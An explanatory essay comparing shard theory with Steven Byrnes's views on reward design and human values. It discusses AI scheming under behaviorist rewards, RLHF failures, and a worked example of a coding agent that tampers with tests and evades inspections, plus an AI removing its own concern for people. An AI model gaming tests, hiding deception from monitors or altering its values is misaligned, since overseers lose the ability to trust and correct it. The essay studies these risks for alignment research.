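In his AXRP interview, Pope compared giving an AI human values to copying a painting. A photograph captures the visible details better than a human copyist, but it misses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. The copyist gets some of that right without trying, because he makes the copy the same way the original was made. Human values probably have features that nobody has thought to list, so Pope would train AI by a process as close as possible to the human one. He thought existing methods were already fairly close, since brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement learning on top.

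Byrnes also uses people as his example, but he puts more emphasis on the rewards. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he imagines a game-playing program that gets +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing. If its programmers swap the two numbers, the same learning algorithm will become superb at losing. So knowing that people learn kindness through reinforcement doesn't help a developer much if they don't know what the reinforcement was. Byrnes says nobody knows the right reward function for a powerful AI.

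Pope's painting analogy arguably supports Byrnes's side here. The innate rewards are part of the process that produces human values, so a faithful copy of that process should include them, even the features nobody has noticed. Pope can reply that the details of the rewards don't matter much, since people with different genes still mostly come to care about others. But any two people's rewards are probably much more alike than a person's and a language model's.

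### "Good reinforcement events"

This disagreement came up in the comments on Pope and Turner's post. The reader who thought that society's feedback teaches people to cooperate doubted that it would work on beings more powerful than us. One reply was that developers have far more control over an AI's rewards than society has over anyone's, and could simply reinforce cooperation. A commenter from shard theory's side replied that power was irrelevant, because people become kinder through the reward that other people's reactions trigger in their brains, so "let's figure out how to supply good reinforcement events to AI agents". This commenter expected the approach to generalize pretty well.

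The reader thought it sounded like reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In one known failure, a robot hand learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it seemed to be holding an object. The reader also gave the example of a programmer who talks openly about a possible security flaw, which may alarm the users and so teach the programmer to keep quiet.

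Shard theorists accepted that this was one pressure towards deception, but wanted to compare the prediction with how people turn out. If something like RLHF is the only process known to have produced human values, an argument that such processes can't work should explain why they work in people.

The commenter who appears to be Byrnes withheld judgment on this proposal until somebody stated the rewards. He was open to a weaker claim, that there are some fairly obvious things to try and no strong reason to think they will or won't produce a friendly AI. His response seems reasonable, because the phrase "good reinforcement events" describes what developers need but gives them no way to recognise such an event before they see the result.

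### Byrnes's case against rewarding outward behaviour

By 2025 Byrnes was willing to predict that an AI trained with a "behaviorist" reward function will scheme, which means acting cooperatively while looking for opportunities to do something terrible. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, published that July, he calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on what the AI visibly does or on the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in AI research are of this kind, including those used in RLHF. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, and that an AI will learn the difference.

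The prediction is mainly about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that has a person's abilities and uses techniques similar to the brain's. Byrnes thinks it also applies to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. The post condenses *Self-dialogue*, from February 2025, in which he wrote that he had long felt confused about the question.

Developers could set traps by giving the AI a tempting chance to break the rules and punishing it if it does. Byrnes thinks this would teach the AI to recognise traps. He compares the AI to a prisoner whom the guards have punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still want to leave.

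A reader thought Byrnes should conclude that scheming might happen, not that it was certain to. The reader argued that the AI systems that help supervise training don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the AI in training can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes rewrote part of the post in response but kept his main conclusion.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment in *Reward Function Design* (December 2025) to explain why people don't all become schemers. A supernatural being offers to destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for your spouse, and nobody will ever find out. Byrnes would refuse, he thinks because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself, so accepting would bring a penalty even though nobody could catch him. In his account, people learn what to feel compassion for when others are present, and this learning largely pauses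 when others are absent, so they don't gradually learn that hurting someone far away is fine.

### The call for more research on rewards

Byrnes wants a research field devoted to questions about reward design. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. A reply under *Reward Function Design*, apparently by Byrnes, distinguishes finding a good reward from deciding what an AI should want. If developers could write the desired motivation perfectly as code, they could put it straight into the AI's planner and wouldn't need reinforcement learning.

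The essay in Asterisk similarly argues that AI researchers have largely mastered two of the three main ingredients of modern AI, the architectures and learning rules, but have barely explored the third, the training signals. Evolution has explored them at length. When a young songbird practises alone, for example, its dopamine neurons signal how close each note is to the song it learned from an older bird. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The author suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts.

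But the author expects such work to need huge brain-mapping projects, and doubts it would give quick results. Even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent AI. The author also concedes that Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety if language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design. A reader of Byrnes's call for a new field was more optimistic on this point. The reader thought many of the same questions arose for developers of language models, who also have to choose rewards, often by having a second model judge answers against written principles.

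### One coding agent and two reward functions

Suppose both sides accept that innate human circuits take learned predictions as input. An example makes it easier to judge whether this removes the practical disagreement.

A company trains an AI agent to repair faulty software. An honest repair passes the software's tests 40% of the time, but the agent can also tamper with the tests so that they always pass. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, but gets −3 instead if a routine inspection finds tampering. Inspections catch 80% of crude tampering but only 10% of subtle tampering. The average reward for subtle tampering is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, more than the 0.4 for honest repairs.

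Now the company adds a learned predictor, which uses the agent's internal activity to estimate the probability that a full inspection would find tampering. Engineers train it only on the few sessions they inspect line by line. In all other sessions it makes estimates but doesn't learn, much like the brain's person detector in Byrnes's account. The company subtracts the estimate from the reward.

| What the agent does | Reward from outward behaviour | Forecast | Reward minus forecast |
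|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Crude tampering | −2.2 | 0.9 | −3.1 |
| Subtle tampering | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Honest work now gets the highest reward. The pause in learning is essential because routine inspections miss most subtle tampering. If the predictor also learned from those inspections, its forecast would fall towards 0.1 for subtle tampering and towards 0 for honest work. Tampering would then get the higher reward again, 0.5 compared with 0.4 for honest work.

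A learned predictor may have no access to the agent's thoughts. RLHF commonly uses one that people have trained on examples of good and bad answers, but its only input is the finished answer, so Byrnes still calls the reward behaviorist. In the example, an honest mistake and a deliberate trick might change the code in the same way, and only a predictor that reads the agent's internal activity would have a chance of telling them apart.

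Even that predictor can fail. A reader of Byrnes's July 2025 post pointed out that an AI might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. If the agent came to think of subtle tampering as tidying up the tests, and the forecast fell to 0.1, tampering would earn 0.5 and honest work only 0.3. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that his pessimistic argument applies equally to some rewards that depend on inner states, such as a reward for curiosity. He also regretted that the post didn't explain in detail how the argument fails for people who aren't psychopaths.

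The predictor also needs a reliable ground truth, and a commenter on the Team Shard overview asked what could provide one for deception. Developers are better off than the genome here because they can inspect some of the AI's work and label it, though they can label only the deception they recognise.

Shard theorists have no reason to object to the second reward function. It still works by reinforcement, and one commenter in the exchange about good reinforcement events had already said that an AI should be rewarded for doing the right thing for the right reasons. But if people learn to care about others partly through brain circuits that respond to what the person is thinking, shard theorists can no longer argue that rewards for outward behaviour should be enough for AI because they are enough for people.

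### Different priorities and different predictions

Much of the remaining disagreement is about research priorities. Byrnes wants neuroscientists to map the circuits behind human social instincts and AI researchers to look for new kinds of reward. Pope and Turner want to learn how reinforcement turns into values, in people and in neural networks. They could disagree about these priorities even if they expected the same result from every possible reward function. Pope thinks today's language models already learn in much the same way as people, whereas Byrnes is preparing for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

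The two sides also make different predictions about the coding agent. Suppose the company rewards only outward behaviour. Byrnes would expect a sufficiently capable agent to learn that tampering is good as long as nobody notices. In the 2022 comments, a shard theory proponent replied that reward strengthens whatever thoughts produced the behaviour, and these may have nothing to do with deceiving anyone. An agent that had stumbled on tampering might just acquire a habit of editing confusing tests. The commenter wanted to reconsider whether a model would probably become deceptive, rather than assume it.

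Developers could test this by truthfully telling the trained agent which sessions they will inspect. An agent that tampers merely out of habit should do so about equally often in inspected and uninspected sessions, while one that has learned to avoid getting caught should tamper mostly in uninspected ones.

The result may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about how to get reward with behaviour that gets reward without such reasoning. In the model, if training is varied enough, reasoning about reward becomes dominant even if it is rare at the start. Working out what the scorer will accept is useful in almost any task, whereas a habit of editing tests is useful only in programming. The model gives some support to Byrnes's worry, but it can't show how much variety a real system would need.

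In 2022 Byrnes saw no strong reason to think the obvious approaches would fail, but in February 2026 he published a post titled *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Some of his disagreement with shard theory's proponents is therefore newer than the argument over the word "crude".

Pope and Byrnes may also disagree about what happens once an AI has acquired some good values, and they could do so even if they agreed on every detail of the human reward function. According to the Team Shard overview, partial success is worth having, because an AI that cares about people among many other things might still leave them a share of the future. A commenter who appears to be Byrnes replied that such an AI might alter itself to remove its concern for people, as someone might remove a craving for junk food if they could. He thought it would be hard to prevent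 this with rewards, because developers would have to read what the AI was thinking about its own desires.
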